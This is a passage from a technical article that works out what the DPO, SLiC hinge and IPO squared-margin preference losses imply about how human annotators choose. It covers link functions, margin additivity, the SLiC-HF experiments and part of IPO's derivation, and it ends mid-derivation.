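# What hinge, squared-margin and prospect-theory preference losses assume about how people choose

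## How a training loss can imply a model of human choice

Preference optimisation trains a language model on judgements about which of two responses is better. Each example consists of a prompt, two responses and one judgement from an annotator, who is usually a person but sometimes another language model. Developers collect comparisons because people find it easier to say which of two answers they like than to write an ideal answer or give an answer a calibrated grade.

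The older procedure for using such data is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers fit a reward model, a network that gives each response a number, and then train the language model to produce responses with high numbers. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) replaced the two stages with a single loss on the language model. Its method, DPO, assumes that people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that turns two numbers into the probability of picking one option over the other. Three related methods keep the single stage and change the loss. SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration) uses a hinge loss, IPO (identity preference optimisation) uses a squared distance from a target margin, and KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimisation) uses a value function from prospect theory, a psychological account of how people weigh gains and losses.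 It is less obvious what, if anything, these losses assume about people. The answer bears on what the trained model does when annotators disagree, choose in cycles or make mistakes.

### Scores and margins

When many annotators compare two responses, y and y', to the same prompt x, some share of their judgements will favour y. That share is the preference probability η, and a choice model is any rule that gives η for every pair of responses.

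A policy, in this literature, is a language model seen as a probability distribution over responses. The reference policy π₀ is normally the model as it stood before preference training, and it stays fixed while training changes the policy π. The log-ratio of a response is

log [ π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ],

which is positive if training has made the response more likely and negative if training has made it less likely. In DPO and IPO the log-ratio serves as the score of a response, the single number that stands for how good it is. SLiC uses the log-probability, log π(y | x), instead. The margin d is the score of y minus the score of y'.

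A positive margin means that the policy gives y higher odds against y' than the reference policy does, but y' may still be the more likely response. Suppose the reference policy produces y 1% of the time and y' 10% of the time. A log-ratio margin of 1.39 multiplies the odds of y against y' by four, from 0.1 to 0.4, so the policy still produces y' two and a half times as often as y. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) add in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* that both responses can lose probability while the margin between them moves in the right direction.

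### Noise and the link function

The usual route from numbers to choices is random utility. An annotator attaches a value u(y) to one response and u(y') to the other, but noise enters each valuation, because attention slips or because this annotator's taste differs from the next one's. The annotator picks y if

u(y) + ε > u(y') + ε',

that is, if the noise difference ε' − ε is smaller than u(y) − u(y'). The preference probability is therefore η = F(u(y) − u(y')), where F is the distribution function of the noise difference. F is the link function, the increasing function that turns a margin into a preference probability. Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, gives this correspondence for language-model training and reads the noise as individual departures from a common average value.

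The psychologist L. L. Thurstone set out this idea in 1927 in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*. He supposed that each stimulus sets off a "discriminal process" in the observer, a term chosen to leave open whether the process was psychical, neural, chemical or electrical. He took the noise to be normal, so his link function is the cumulative normal curve. The full form of the law, given in *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences*, lets the amount of noise differ between stimuli and the two noise terms correlate. Case V, the simplest version, assumes equal and uncorrelated noise. In the nationality study, Thurstone applied Case V to a group of observers with one judgement from each, so the noise included differences between people as well as variation within one person. The economist Daniel McFadden recalls in Access Magazine that he drew on Thurstone, Marschak and Luce when he turned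 the same reasoning into practical statistical models of choice between discrete alternatives.

If the noise difference follows a logistic distribution, the result is the Bradley–Terry model:

η = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(y) − u(y')))) = exp(u(y)) / (exp(u(y)) + exp(u(y'))).

Choices between responses follow the Luce choice rule when each response carries independent noise from a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve that statisticians use for extreme values. Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023) explain in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* that psychologists know the formula by this name. They call it a reasonable hypothesis and add that the right assumption is essentially an empirical question.

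If the noise difference is uniform, the choice probability follows a straight line, η = ½ + c·d for some constant c, until it reaches 0 or 1 and stays there. This is the linear choice model. Two independent errors with the same distribution never have a uniform difference. For example, two independent uniform errors have a triangular difference, which gives an S-shaped link function. A uniform difference can arise when a single uniform error raises one response by exactly as much as it lowers the other.

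The three models are hard to tell apart when preferences are mild. The table gives the margin for each preference probability, scaled so that all three curves have the same slope at even odds.

| Preference probability η | Logistic (Bradley–Terry) | Normal (Thurstone) | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.80 | 1.39 | 1.34 | 1.20 |
| 0.95 | 2.94 | 2.62 | 1.80 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 3.71 | 1.96 |
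| 1.00 | infinite | infinite | 2.00 |

Different assumptions about the noise in people's judgements disagree only when choice probabilities are high. If people prefer one response in 99 of 100 judgements, the margin could be two or nearly five, depending on the noise distribution. Collecting only one judgement per pair gives no direct way to determine which is correct.

### Working back from a loss

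A pairwise loss is a function φ of the margin. A judgement for y costs φ(d) and a judgement for y' costs φ(−d). Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, put DPO, IPO and the pairwise part of SLiC into this one form, with φ logistic, squared or hinge. Averaged over annotators, the cost of a pair is

η·φ(d) + (1 − η)·φ(−d).

To find out what the loss implies about choice, treat d as a free number and look for the value that makes this cost smallest. If every η has its own best margin, the relation also runs backwards: given a margin, one can read off the η for which it is best. That inverse is the implied link function. For a smooth loss, setting the derivative to zero gives it directly:

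η = φ'(−d) / (φ'(d) + φ'(−d)).

If different preference probabilities η share the same best margin, the margin no longer determines η and the loss implies no link function. The simplest example is φ(d) = −d, which rewards a larger margin. The average loss is then (1 − 2η)·d, which has no minimum unless annotators split evenly, so majorities of 51% and 99% both push the margin towards infinity.

DPO's loss is φ(d) = log(1 + exp(−βd)), where β is a positive constant that the developer sets. Its derivative is −β / (1 + exp(βd)), and the formula above reduces to η = 1 / (1 + exp(−βd)), the Bradley–Terry model with βd in place of the difference in value. Solved for the margin, this reads

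βd = log(η / (1 − η)).

Wills and colleagues prove the same result as a lemma, in which the margin is infinite when annotators are unanimous. If 80% of judgements favour y, then βd = log 4, or about 1.39, so the log-ratio margin d is 1.39/β. At β = 1, the policy multiplies the reference odds of y against y' by four. At β = 0.1, the margin is 13.9 and the factor is 4¹⁰, about a million. Tang and colleagues found that all their losses worked reasonably well at β = 0.1.

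Several losses can imply the same link function, so a choice model does not determine the loss. Tang and colleagues list some losses from the classification literature that no preference method had yet used, including the exponential loss exp(−d) and the Savage loss 1/(1 + exp(d))². With β = 1, the same calculation gives the logistic curve for both. The Savage loss has the same best margin as DPO's loss. The exponential loss also has a best margin, but it is half as large, 0.69 at η = 0.8.

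### Where DPO's loss comes from

Rafailov and colleagues worked in the opposite direction, from a choice model to a loss. They began with the objective of the older two-stage procedure, which is to find the policy that maximises

average reward r(x, y) − β × KL(π, π₀),

where the KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference. The policy that solves this problem has a known form:

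π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, which makes the probabilities add to one and which nobody can afford to compute. Taking logarithms and rearranging expresses the reward through the policy:

r(x, y) = β · log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] + β · log Z(x).

In the Bradley–Terry model, only the difference between the two rewards matters. Z(x) is the same for both responses, so it cancels, leaving β times the log-ratio margin d. Maximising the likelihood of the recorded judgements then means minimising −log σ(βd), where σ is the logistic function. This is the DPO loss, which can also be written as log(1 + exp(−βd)).

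The derivation uses two separate assumptions. The score is a log-ratio because the objective is KL-regularised, which involves no claim about annotators. The function φ is logistic because the derivation uses the Bradley–Terry model. Replacing the logistic curve with the cumulative normal curve gives a Thurstone version of DPO with the same scores but a different φ.

### Margins have to add up

So far the margin of each pair has been free. In training it is not, because the policy gives each response one score, and differences between scores add up. For any three responses a, b and c,

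d(a, c) = d(a, b) + d(b, c).

Suppose 80% of judgements prefer a to b and 80% prefer b to c. Under Bradley–Terry, each of these margins is 1.39, so the margin from a to c must be 2 × 1.39, and 94.1% of judgements prefer a to c. Thurstone's model gives 95.4%. The linear choice model gives 110%, which is capped at 100%, so the model predicts unanimity.

Now suppose that annotators also prefer a to c 80% of the time. These preferences are consistently ordered, since a beats b, b beats c and a beats c, and nothing about them is irrational. Yet no set of scores reproduces them under any of the three models. Wills and colleagues note that cycles break the adding-up condition but that consistently ordered preferences can break it too, and they measure the size of the failure with a quantity they call triangle-curl. A larger network does not help, because the failure comes from using a single score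 with a fixed link function.

Minimizing the DPO loss produces a compromise between the three pairs. With β = 1, a margin of 1.39 would match the annotators' 80% preference on each pair. If the data contain the pairs equally often, however, the loss is smallest at margins of 0.97 for a over b, 0.97 for b over c and 1.94 for a over c. The fitted preference probabilities are then 72.5%, 72.5% and 87.5%.

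Because margins must add up, the preference probabilities among three responses can refute a link function, as the figures of 94.1% and 95.4% show. A single pair is not enough, because any preference probability strictly between 0 and 1 corresponds to some margin under all three models. Kallus uses the adding-up condition to train a policy without fixing the link function beforehand. A wrong link function could fit the data equally well only by stretching the margins in a way that still lets them add up. If the responses are varied enough, the only such stretch is a uniform rescaling, so the data determine the ranking of the responses and the relative sizes of their margins. This still requires that some link function exists. In the example with 80% on all three pairs, scores of 2, 1 and 0 reproduce the data if the link function is allowed to stay at 80% for every margin from 1 to 2. No link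 function fits a cycle, in which majorities prefer a to b, b to c and c to a, because the three margins would all have to be positive and yet add up to zero.

### What a loss needs and what it returns

Papers on preference losses often discuss "assumptions" without separating three things: the conditions for a loss to be well defined, the conditions for it to reproduce the preference probabilities, and the policy it returns when the preferences do not meet the second set of conditions.

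A pairwise loss can be well defined with almost no assumptions about how annotators choose. Tang and colleagues make no assumption on the structure of preferences, and they mainly require φ to slope downwards at zero, so that the loss pushes the margin towards the preferred response. They also prove that the policy with the smallest loss is the one the two-stage procedure would reach with the best-fitting reward model under the same φ. Their proof does not use Bradley–Terry, so the claim that DPO is equivalent to reinforcement learning from human feedback holds even if people choose in some quite different way. In that case, though, the further claim that this reward is the one people have in their heads does not hold.

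That claim is about reproducing the preference probabilities, and it also requires that the annotators' link function be the one the loss implies, that the resulting margins add up, and that the policy be flexible enough to express them. When these conditions hold, the method works. Dumoulin and colleagues simulated an annotator who followed the Luce choice rule when choosing between numbers from −10 to 10, with preferences concentrated around two separate peaks. A small network trained on 32,768 simulated comparisons recovered both peaks and their shapes. They use "annotator misspecification" to mean a mismatch between how annotators choose and how the model assumes they choose.

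Bradley–Terry is an assumption about the data set, and it can also hold for reasons that have nothing to do with psychology. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that Bradley–Terry fits exactly whenever the winning and losing responses come from two independent sources. For example, a developer who takes every winner from a strong model and every loser from a weak one produces Bradley–Terry data without any human judgments. The score of a response is then the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the strong model to its probability under the weak one.

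When preferences do not fit the model that a loss implies, training still returns a policy, but which one depends on details that would not matter if they did fit. For the logistic loss, one such detail is how often the data contain each pair. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the result is the Bradley–Terry model closest to the true preference probabilities in KL divergence, with each pair weighted by its frequency. In the three-response example, suppose the annotators' preferences stay the same but the data contain the pair a and c ten times as often as either of the others. The fitted probabilities move from 72.5%, 72.5% and 87.5% to 67.5%, 67.5% and 81.2%. With a reference policy that gives each response a probability of one third and β = 1, the trained policy produces a 58% of the time instead of 66%.

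The shape of φ also matters when preferences don't fit Bradley–Terry. The exponential loss implies the same link function as DPO's, and the two reproduce the same probabilities on preferences that do fit. On the three pairs at 80%, compared equally often, the exponential loss gives 71.6%, 71.6% and 86.4%, which differs slightly from DPO's compromise. Tang and colleagues note that if each pair could have its own margin, all the losses they consider would agree on the margin's sign, and therefore on which response the majority prefers, though the sizes could differ drastically. They conjecture that some of this carries over to models with one score per response where Bradley–Terry is approximately right. The signs cannot all match the majority's preferences in a cycle, because no scores put a above b, b above c and c above a.

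## SLiC's hinge loss

A hinge loss falls in a straight line until it reaches zero and then stays there. Its best-known use is in support vector machines, classifiers that draw a boundary between two classes with as wide a gap around it as possible. An example adds to the loss if it lies on the wrong side of the boundary or inside the gap. SLiC applies the same shape to pairs of responses. The original version ranked two responses by their similarity to a human-written text. In *SLiC-HF* (HF stands for human feedback), Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023) ranked them by human preference instead.

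DPO's loss has a different best margin for every preference probability. Under the hinge, nearly all majorities share one.

### The loss and its score

For a prompt x, a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻, the loss is

max(0, δ − log π(y⁺ | x) + log π(y⁻ | x)) − λ · log π(y_ref | x).

The part inside max( ) is the calibration term. It is zero when the log-probability of y⁺ exceeds that of y⁻ by at least δ, a positive number that the developer chooses. Otherwise, it equals the amount by which the difference falls short of δ. The part with λ is a regularisation term, the ordinary cross-entropy loss of supervised fine-tuning. It raises the probability of a target response y_ref, and λ sets its weight. Zhao and colleagues use it to keep the model close to its fine-tuned starting point. A KL penalty would serve the same purpose and performed similarly in the earlier work on SLiC,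 but it needs a second copy of the model in memory.

This loss scores a response by its log-probability, without comparing it to a reference policy. Suppose a model starts out producing y 1% of the time and y' 10% of the time, and an annotator prefers y. With δ = 1, the calibration term reaches zero only when y is e ≈ 2.72 times as likely as y', so training has to multiply the ratio of their probabilities by about 27. If the annotator prefers y' instead, the starting margin is already 2.30, so the term is zero and the judgement has no effect. Under DPO, the policy and the reference policy start as the same model, so all margins start at zero and every judgement has some effect. Tang and colleagues used log-ratios when they put SLiC into a common form with DPO and IPO. The algebra below holds for either score, but δ is a margin between log-probabilities in one case and between log-ratios in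 the other.

### The experiments of 2023

Zhao and colleagues tested the method on one task, summarising Reddit posts. They had 117,000 training posts with reference summaries and 64,000 human comparisons between summaries that other models had written. Their main model was T5-Large, with 770 million parameters, and they set δ to 1.0.

SLiC-HF obtains training pairs in two ways. SLiC-HF-direct takes the winners and losers from the human comparisons. In SLiC-HF-sample-rank, the fine-tuned model writes eight summaries of each post, and an 11-billion-parameter ranking model trained on the human comparisons picks winners in a knockout tournament. In a variant, a reward model grades each summary separately. The ranking model matched held-out human judgements 73.23% of the time and the reward model 71.34%.

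The table gives the average length of the summaries and how often the ranking model ranked them above the reference summaries. The SLiC-HF rows use the reference summaries as y_ref. Replacing these with the best-ranked sample made little difference.

| Training | Words | Win rate against reference |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 23.6 | 45.0% |
| Further fine-tuning on summaries people preferred | 31.2 | 51.7% |
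| Further fine-tuning on the best of eight samples (ranking model) | 28.3 | 65.4% |
| SLiC-HF-direct | 41.0 | 82.9% |
| SLiC-HF-sample-rank, reward model | 38.4 | 82.4% |
| SLiC-HF-sample-rank, ranking model | 38.0 | 86.2% |

The judge in this table is the same ranking model that chose the pairs for the last row, which favours that row, so the human evaluation is better evidence. On 100 posts, raters chose the SLiC-HF summary as the best of four 73% of the time, against 13% for the reference summary and 5% for each of the two fine-tuned models. Zhao and colleagues also compared their 770-million-parameter model with other researchers' 6-billion-parameter model from 2020, which was trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters preferred SLiC-HF 66% to 34% when the ranking model had chosen its training pairs. When the reward model had chosen them, raters preferred it 56% to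 44%, which was not statistically significant. The SLiC-HF summaries were somewhat longer, and the two systems scored about the same at equal length.

An 11-billion-parameter version raised the win rate against the references to 96.1%, while sampling 64 summaries per post instead of eight barely changed it. The method also needed about a quarter as much memory for model weights as the reinforcement learning setup. None of these experiments compares the hinge with another pairwise loss on the same pairs, so they are evidence that the method as a whole works but provide little evidence about how the raters chose.

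### One target for every majority

With SLiC's scores, the margin d is log π(y | x) − log π(y' | x). Leaving the regularisation term aside, the average cost of a pair is

η · max(0, δ − d) + (1 − η) · max(0, δ + d).

This function consists of three straight pieces:

- For d below −δ, the cost is η(δ − d), with slope −η.
- For d between −δ and δ, it is δ + (1 − 2η)d, with slope 1 − 2η.
- For d above δ, it is (1 − η)(δ + d), with slope 1 − η.

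If η is strictly between one half and one, the loss falls until d = δ and rises after it, so the best margin is δ. If η is strictly between zero and one half, the best margin is −δ by symmetry. When annotators split evenly (η = 1/2), the loss is constant from −δ to δ, so every margin in that range is equally good. When they unanimously prefer y (η = 1), the loss is zero for any margin of at least δ, so every such margin is optimal.

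Majorities of 51% and 99% therefore have the same target, but reaching it lowers the average loss much more for the larger majority. With δ = 1, moving from a margin of 0 to 1 lowers the average loss from 1 to 0.98 when η is 51%, and from 1 to 0.02 when η is 99%.

The general formula for an implied link function fails for the hinge loss. It gives a preference probability of one half at every margin strictly between −δ and δ, and one at every margin above δ. Every probability between one half and one corresponds to the single point d = δ, where the loss has a corner and no definite slope, so a fitted margin of exactly δ is compatible with anything from an even split to unanimity.

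Statisticians reached the same conclusion about support vector machines. Duarte Silva (2023), in *Probabilistic Vector Machines*, cites a 2002 result by Lin that standard support vector machines carry little information about class probabilities beyond the predicted class. Franc, Zien and Schölkopf (2011), in *Support Vector Machines as Probabilistic Models*, explain that as the sample grows, the classifier's real-valued output converges to +1 or −1, depending on which class is more probable, under certain conditions on its flexibility and regularisation. With limited data, or a classifier too rigid to reach that limit, the outputs vary much more. Practitioners often fit a logistic curve to the outputs to get probabilities, which Franc and colleagues report works well but explains nothing. A developer could do the same with SLiC margins and held-out judgements, but the curve could recover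 strength of preference only where training had failed to bring the margins to δ.

The regularisation term is one reason why training may stop short of δ. Suppose there are only two possible responses, and the target responses y_ref are y in a share q of cases. Between −δ and δ, the slope of the full loss is then (1 − 2η) + λ(π(y | x) − q), and setting it to zero gives

π(y | x) = q + (2η − 1)/λ.

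With q = ½, λ = 1 and δ = 1, a 55% majority gives y a probability of 60% and a 60% majority gives it 70%. From about 62% upwards, the margin stays at 1 and y has a probability of 73%. The full loss can therefore make the probability reflect the strength of small majorities, which the calibration term alone cannot do. But the relation between majority and probability depends on λ and on the mix of target responses, so it reflects the developer's settings rather than the noise in people's judgements.

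### Annotators who fit the hinge

The simplest annotators for this loss rank the responses and always pick the higher-ranked one, so η is zero or one for every pair. Any scores that follow their ranking with gaps of at least δ bring the calibration term to zero. For example, three responses in order can have scores of 2δ, δ and 0. The first and third can differ by 2δ because a unanimous preference sets no upper limit on the margin.

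The hinge loss also allows for noisy annotators, provided the majority is right on every pair. Agreement can be 51% on one pair and 95% on another, for any reason, and the best margin still has the correct sign. This assumption is much weaker than Bradley–Terry, which fixes how quickly agreement must rise with the difference in value. It also depends on what "right" means. If 51% of people like short answers and 49% like long ones, nobody has made an error, but the minority has the same effect on the target as a few careless errors. With noisy judgements on three or more responses, margins have to add up, so they cannot all be exactly δ.

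The hinge loss suits preferences without noise, and SLiC-HF-sample-rank largely provides them. If the ranking model's more likely answer is always used, the same pair in the same order always gets the same winner, so disagreement among the original human raters is removed before the hinge loss is applied. The knockout format also prevents cycles within a list, because eight summaries are compared in only seven matches and each loser is eliminated. SLiC-HF-direct takes its pairs from the raters' own judgments, which can include both disagreements and cycles.

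### A likelihood with an outcome missing

There is another way to look for a choice model in a loss. DPO's loss is the negative logarithm of a probability, so exp(−loss) gives back the probability of the recorded judgement. Applied to the calibration term, the same step gives

exp(−max(0, δ − d)) for a judgement in favour of y, and

exp(−max(0, δ + d)) for a judgement in favour of y'.

To be probabilities, these would have to add up to one, or at least to a constant that we could divide by. But their sum varies with the margin d. With δ = 1, it is 0.74 at d = 0 and 1.14 at d = 1, and it approaches 1 as d grows.

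Sollich (2002), in *Bayesian Methods for Support Vector Machines*, dealt with the same problem for classifiers. He multiplied both expressions by a constant, 1/(1 + exp(−2δ)) in the present notation, so that their sum never exceeds one. He assigned the remaining probability to a third outcome, which he called "don't know". For preference data, this would be an annotator who gives no answer. The next table gives the three probabilities for δ = 1.

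| Margin d | Picks y | Picks y' | No answer | Share for y among those who answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32.4% | 32.4% | 35.2% | 50.0% |
| 0.5 | 53.4% | 19.7% | 26.9% | 73.1% |
| 1 | 88.1% | 11.9% | 0.0% | 88.1% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 4.4% | 7.5% | 95.3% |
| 3 | 88.1% | 1.6% | 10.3% | 98.2% |

The last column does follow a link function. For margins between −δ and δ, the two exponentials give

exp(d − δ) / (exp(d − δ) + exp(−d − δ)) = σ(2d).

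Above δ, the numerator is 1 and the share becomes σ(δ + d). The curve looks much like Bradley–Terry, but it bends at δ, where the log-odds go from rising by two per unit of margin to rising by one.

The "no answer" column is an odd description of how people behave. It makes sense that annotators abstain most often when two responses are equally good, but abstention vanishes when the margin is exactly δ and then becomes more common again as the margin grows. Franc and colleagues point out this pattern in Sollich's model and call it counter-intuitive. The "picks y" column is just as strange, because making y better beyond δ doesn't lead more people to pick it. It only leads people who would have picked y' to give no answer.

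The human comparisons used for SLiC-HF record a winner for every pair. If annotators always answer, the three-outcome model can hold only where the probability of "no answer" is zero. That requires a margin of exactly δ or −δ, so every pair in the data would have to split 88.1% to 11.9%.

One might drop the abstentions and keep the bent logistic curve as SLiC's choice model. The hinge does not fit that model by maximum likelihood, however. The negative log-likelihood of a judgement for y among those who answer is

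max(0, δ − d) + log[exp(−max(0, δ − d)) + exp(−max(0, δ + d))].

The added logarithm depends on d, so it moves the minimum. For a pair on which 80% of answers favour y, maximum likelihood gives a margin of 0.69, the solution of σ(2d) = 0.8. The margin is 0.02 for 51% and 3.60 for 99%. The hinge gives 1 in all three cases. Apart from ties and unanimous pairs, where the hinge has no single best margin, the two methods agree only when η is 88.1%. Sollich notes that, in general, dividing by the sum solves the normalisation problem, but the result no longer matches the standard support vector machine.

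His own remedy keeps the hinge solution but changes the assumed process that generates the data. An underlying scoring function generates answers one at a time, and if any answer is "don't know", the whole process restarts with a newly drawn function. Under this procedure, the hinge solution is the most probable scoring function given the data. The model also implies that examples with scores inside the gap are rarer in a completed data set, which has no "don't know" answers, than they would otherwise be.

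Franc and colleagues derived a similar condition in a different way. They showed that the support vector machine is a maximum-likelihood estimate if the overall size of its weights is fixed in advance and the inputs follow a particular non-uniform distribution. They did not know whether any probabilistic model yields the standard version exactly. In preference training, the corresponding condition would be that the data contain few closely matched pairs, with the degree of scarcity depending on the scores. Developers who draw pairs from a model's own samples have no reason to expect this, and samples from one model are often close in quality.

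### Strength, units and length

Because the target is the same for every majority, SLiC cannot make the policy more decisive where people agree more strongly. If 99% of annotators prefer a refusal over dangerous instructions on one prompt, and 51% prefer a list over a paragraph on another, δ = 1 makes both preferred responses 2.72 times as likely as their rivals. A model with only those two responses to choose from on each prompt would still give the dangerous instructions 27% of the time. Reducing this to 1% requires δ = 4.6, which would also make the model produce the list 99% of the time, though only 51% of annotators prefer it. Under DPO with β = 1 and a reference policy that makes both responses equally likely, the model would give the dangerous instructions 1% of the time and the list 51% of the time.

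The margin δ is an arbitrary unit of preference, since no fact about the annotators makes 1.0 more correct than 0.5 or 5. This hardly matters in a support vector machine, because doubling both the margin and all the scores does not change the decisions. A language model's log-probabilities cannot be rescaled so freely, because the probabilities must sum to one, so the developer's choice of δ determines how sharply the policy separates responses.

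Another problem is that SLiC's score tends to be lower for longer responses. The score is the response's log-probability, which is a sum over its tokens, the word fragments that the model generates one by one, and each token contributes a negative number. If an average token has a probability of one half, twenty extra tokens lower the score by 13.9. For SLiC's scores to represent what annotators like, a well-liked long answer must still be more probable, as an exact string of words, than a less-liked short one. There are usually many good ways to write a long answer. If a thousand of them each beat a particular short answer by a margin of 1, the short answer can have a probability of at most 0.04%. A log-ratio initially removes most of this effect, because the reference policy also gives long responses low probabilities.

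In the SLiC-HF-direct experiments, Zhao and colleagues found that summaries kept getting longer even while the calibration loss fell as expected. They had to use the ranking model to pick a good checkpoint, a saved state of the model from partway through training. They hypothesize that the length kept growing because the human comparisons contain summaries unlike those their own model writes. The hinge may also have contributed. When people prefer the shorter summary, its log-probability is often already more than δ higher, so the judgement adds nothing to the loss. When they prefer the longer one, the margin usually falls far short of δ, so a disproportionate share of the judgements that affect training would be ones that favour longer summaries.

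The main defence of the hinge is that strength of preference is easy to misjudge, because the margin that matches a near-unanimous preference depends heavily on the assumed noise. The hinge gives a margin of δ whatever the noise, so a developer who trusts majorities but has no theory of the noise can use it without choosing a link function. It also stops rewarding a larger margin once the margin reaches δ, whereas DPO's loss continues to do so even on a pair with a single recorded judgement.

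Zhao and colleagues make the related argument that people compare summaries more reliably than they grade them, so converting comparisons into grades adds noise. SLiC avoids this noise, they argue, because it uses only the relative rank of two summaries. They estimate the noise by the two-point gap in accuracy between their ranking model and their reward model, and conjecture that avoiding it helps. The version with the ranking model did better with human raters, which is consistent with their conjecture. But both versions used the hinge, so the comparison supports collecting and learning from pairs, which DPO also does, and leaves open whether discarding the strength of a preference is an advantage.

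### Hinges in current preference training

Recent work uses the hinge mostly as a component or as a case within a wider theory. Mohri and Zhong (2026) ask in *Mind the Gap* when a low loss guarantees that a model ranks responses correctly. Neural networks can give near-synonyms almost identical scores. If no available setting of the network can separate a pair's scores by more than a tiny amount, ranking the pair wrongly gives nearly the same loss as ranking it correctly. Mohri and Zhong conclude that the standard losses give no useful guarantee for such networks and that a target margin is necessary.

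One of their inequalities bounds SLiC's error rate. When the model ranks a pair contrary to an annotator's judgement, the loss is at least δ, so the share of judgements it gets wrong is at most the average calibration loss divided by δ. This bound is informative when annotators nearly all agree. But on a pair with a 51% majority, the lowest possible average loss is 0.98δ, so the bound allows an error rate of 98%, although a model that sides with the majority gets only 49% of judgements wrong. DPO's loss satisfies the same inequality with log 2 in place of δ, so the bound by itself is no reason to prefer a hinge.

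Mohri and Zhong also criticise SLiC's uniform margin. A fixed δ requires the model to separate two responses that mean the same thing as far as two that have nothing in common. They propose a logistic loss whose target margin grows with the difference in meaning between the responses. This addresses the problem for responses with similar meanings, but a large difference in meaning doesn't imply a strong preference, since people can be evenly divided between two very different answers.

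*SLIME* (Afanasyev and Iov, 2026) also uses a hinge on log-probabilities as part of its loss. It multiplies the hinge, which has its corner at a margin of 1.5, by a smooth gate that weakens the push as the margin passes 1.0. The paper's gradient analysis averages the log-probability over the tokens of a response, which removes the direct penalty on length. One further term raises the probability of the preferred response, and another stops individual tokens of the rejected response from becoming too improbable. The first of these terms has the same role as SLiC's regularisation term. Without it, a model can widen the margin while both responses become less likely.

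The gate restores some sensitivity to the strength of a preference. At the published settings, the best margin for the gated hinge alone is about 0.8 for a 51% majority and rises to 1.5 at about 82%. It stays there for all larger majorities short of unanimity, as it would under a plain hinge.

Afanasyev and Iov trained three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. On Gemma3-4B, the full loss scored 6.15 on MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability marked out of ten, against 5.15 for DPO. Removing the hinge factor lowered the score to 5.90, while removing the term for the preferred response instead lowered it to 5.21. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, removing the hinge lowered the score from 13.1 to 12.4, which is within the reported uncertainty of about one point either way. They removed four parts of the loss, one at a time, and removing the hinge made the smallest difference on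 both tests.

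## IPO's squared target margin

A hinge loss is the same however far a margin exceeds its target. IPO's loss instead grows with the square of the distance from the target, so it penalizes overshooting as much as falling short, and the best margin again depends on how many people agree. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, derived this loss from a goal for the policy, without adopting a model of how people choose, and concluded that IPO bypasses Bradley–Terry. The squared loss still implies a choice model, in which the probability of a choice is a linear function of the margin, but only some uses of IPO depend on that model.

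### Win rates as the goal

Azar and colleagues call their general objective ΨPO. It is to find the policy π that maximises

average of Ψ(η(y, y')) − τ × KL(π, π₀).

Here y is a response from π, y' is a response from a fixed distribution μ, and η(y, y') is the probability that people prefer y to y'. Ψ can be any function that never decreases, and τ is a positive constant that has the same role as β in DPO. People judge the policy's responses against responses from μ, which in practice is whatever model wrote the responses in the data set.

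If Ψ(η) = log(η/(1 − η)) and Bradley–Terry holds, then Ψ(η(y, y')) equals u(y) − u(y'). Averaging over opponents leaves u(y) minus a constant, so the objective becomes the one behind DPO. This Ψ has no upper limit, so near-unanimous preferences can outweigh the KL term, a problem IPO is meant to correct. It also gives a rise in preference probability from 98% to 99% about as much weight as a rise from 50% to 67%.

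IPO uses the identity function, Ψ(η) = η, which gives it its name. A percentage point then counts the same everywhere, and the first term of the objective becomes the average, over the policy's responses, of

w(y) = average of η(y, y') over opponents y' from μ.

This is the average win rate of y, known in voting theory as its Borda score. The best policy has the same form as in DPO's derivation, with w(y) in place of the reward:

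π(y) = π₀(y) · exp(w(y)/τ) / Z.

The log-ratio margin between two responses is therefore (w(y) − w(y'))/τ. Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so no margin can exceed 1/τ. Azar and colleagues give an example with two responses, where everybody prefers the same one and both μ and the reference policy are uniform. The win rates are 3/4 and 1/4, because half the time a response is compared with a copy of itself and has an even chance of winning. The policy produces the preferred response 62% of the time at τ = 1 and 99.3% of the time at τ = 0.1, so the developer can still control the result through τ when annotators are unanimous.

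### From win rates to single judgements

Nobody observes average win rates directly. A developer could estimate them with a reward model and then use reinforcement learning, but Azar and colleagues wanted a loss that works on recorded comparisons. They begin with a win-rate loss, which is zero at the best policy:

average of [d(y, y') − (w(y) − w(y'))/τ]²,

where y and y' both come from μ. Their Proposition 3 then allows them to replace the difference in win rates with a single judgement I, which is 1 if the annotator picks y and 0 if the annotator picks y':

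average of [d(y, y') − I/τ]².

This judgement loss differs from the win-rate loss for an individual pair. If people split evenly between two responses with equal win rates, the win-rate loss has a target of 0 for that pair, while the judgement loss's target, I/τ, averages 1/(2τ). Averaged over all pairs, however, the two losses differ only by a constant.

To see why, expand both squares. They share the term d², and terms without d do not affect training, so only the products of d with the targets matter. Write s(y) for the log-ratio of y, so that d = s(y) − s(y'). In the judgement loss, the average of d · I is

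average of s(y)·w(y) − average of s(y')·(1 − w(y')) = average of (2w(y) − 1)·s(y).

On the left-hand side, y and y' are independent, so for a given y the opponents y' still follow μ, and the average of I is w(y). For a given y', the average is 1 − w(y'). On the right-hand side, the two averages merge into one because y and y' have the same distribution. The product in the win-rate loss reduces to the same expression because the average win rate against μ, for responses drawn from μ, is one half. The argument therefore requires that both responses be drawn independently from the same distribution μ and that the margin be a difference between two scores.

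Each recorded judgement enters the loss twice, once with the winner listed first and I = 1, and once with the loser listed first and I = 0. If d is now the log-ratio margin of the winner over the loser (Azar and colleagues write it h), the average of the two terms is

½ [(d − 1/τ)² + d²] = (d − 1/(2τ))² + a constant.

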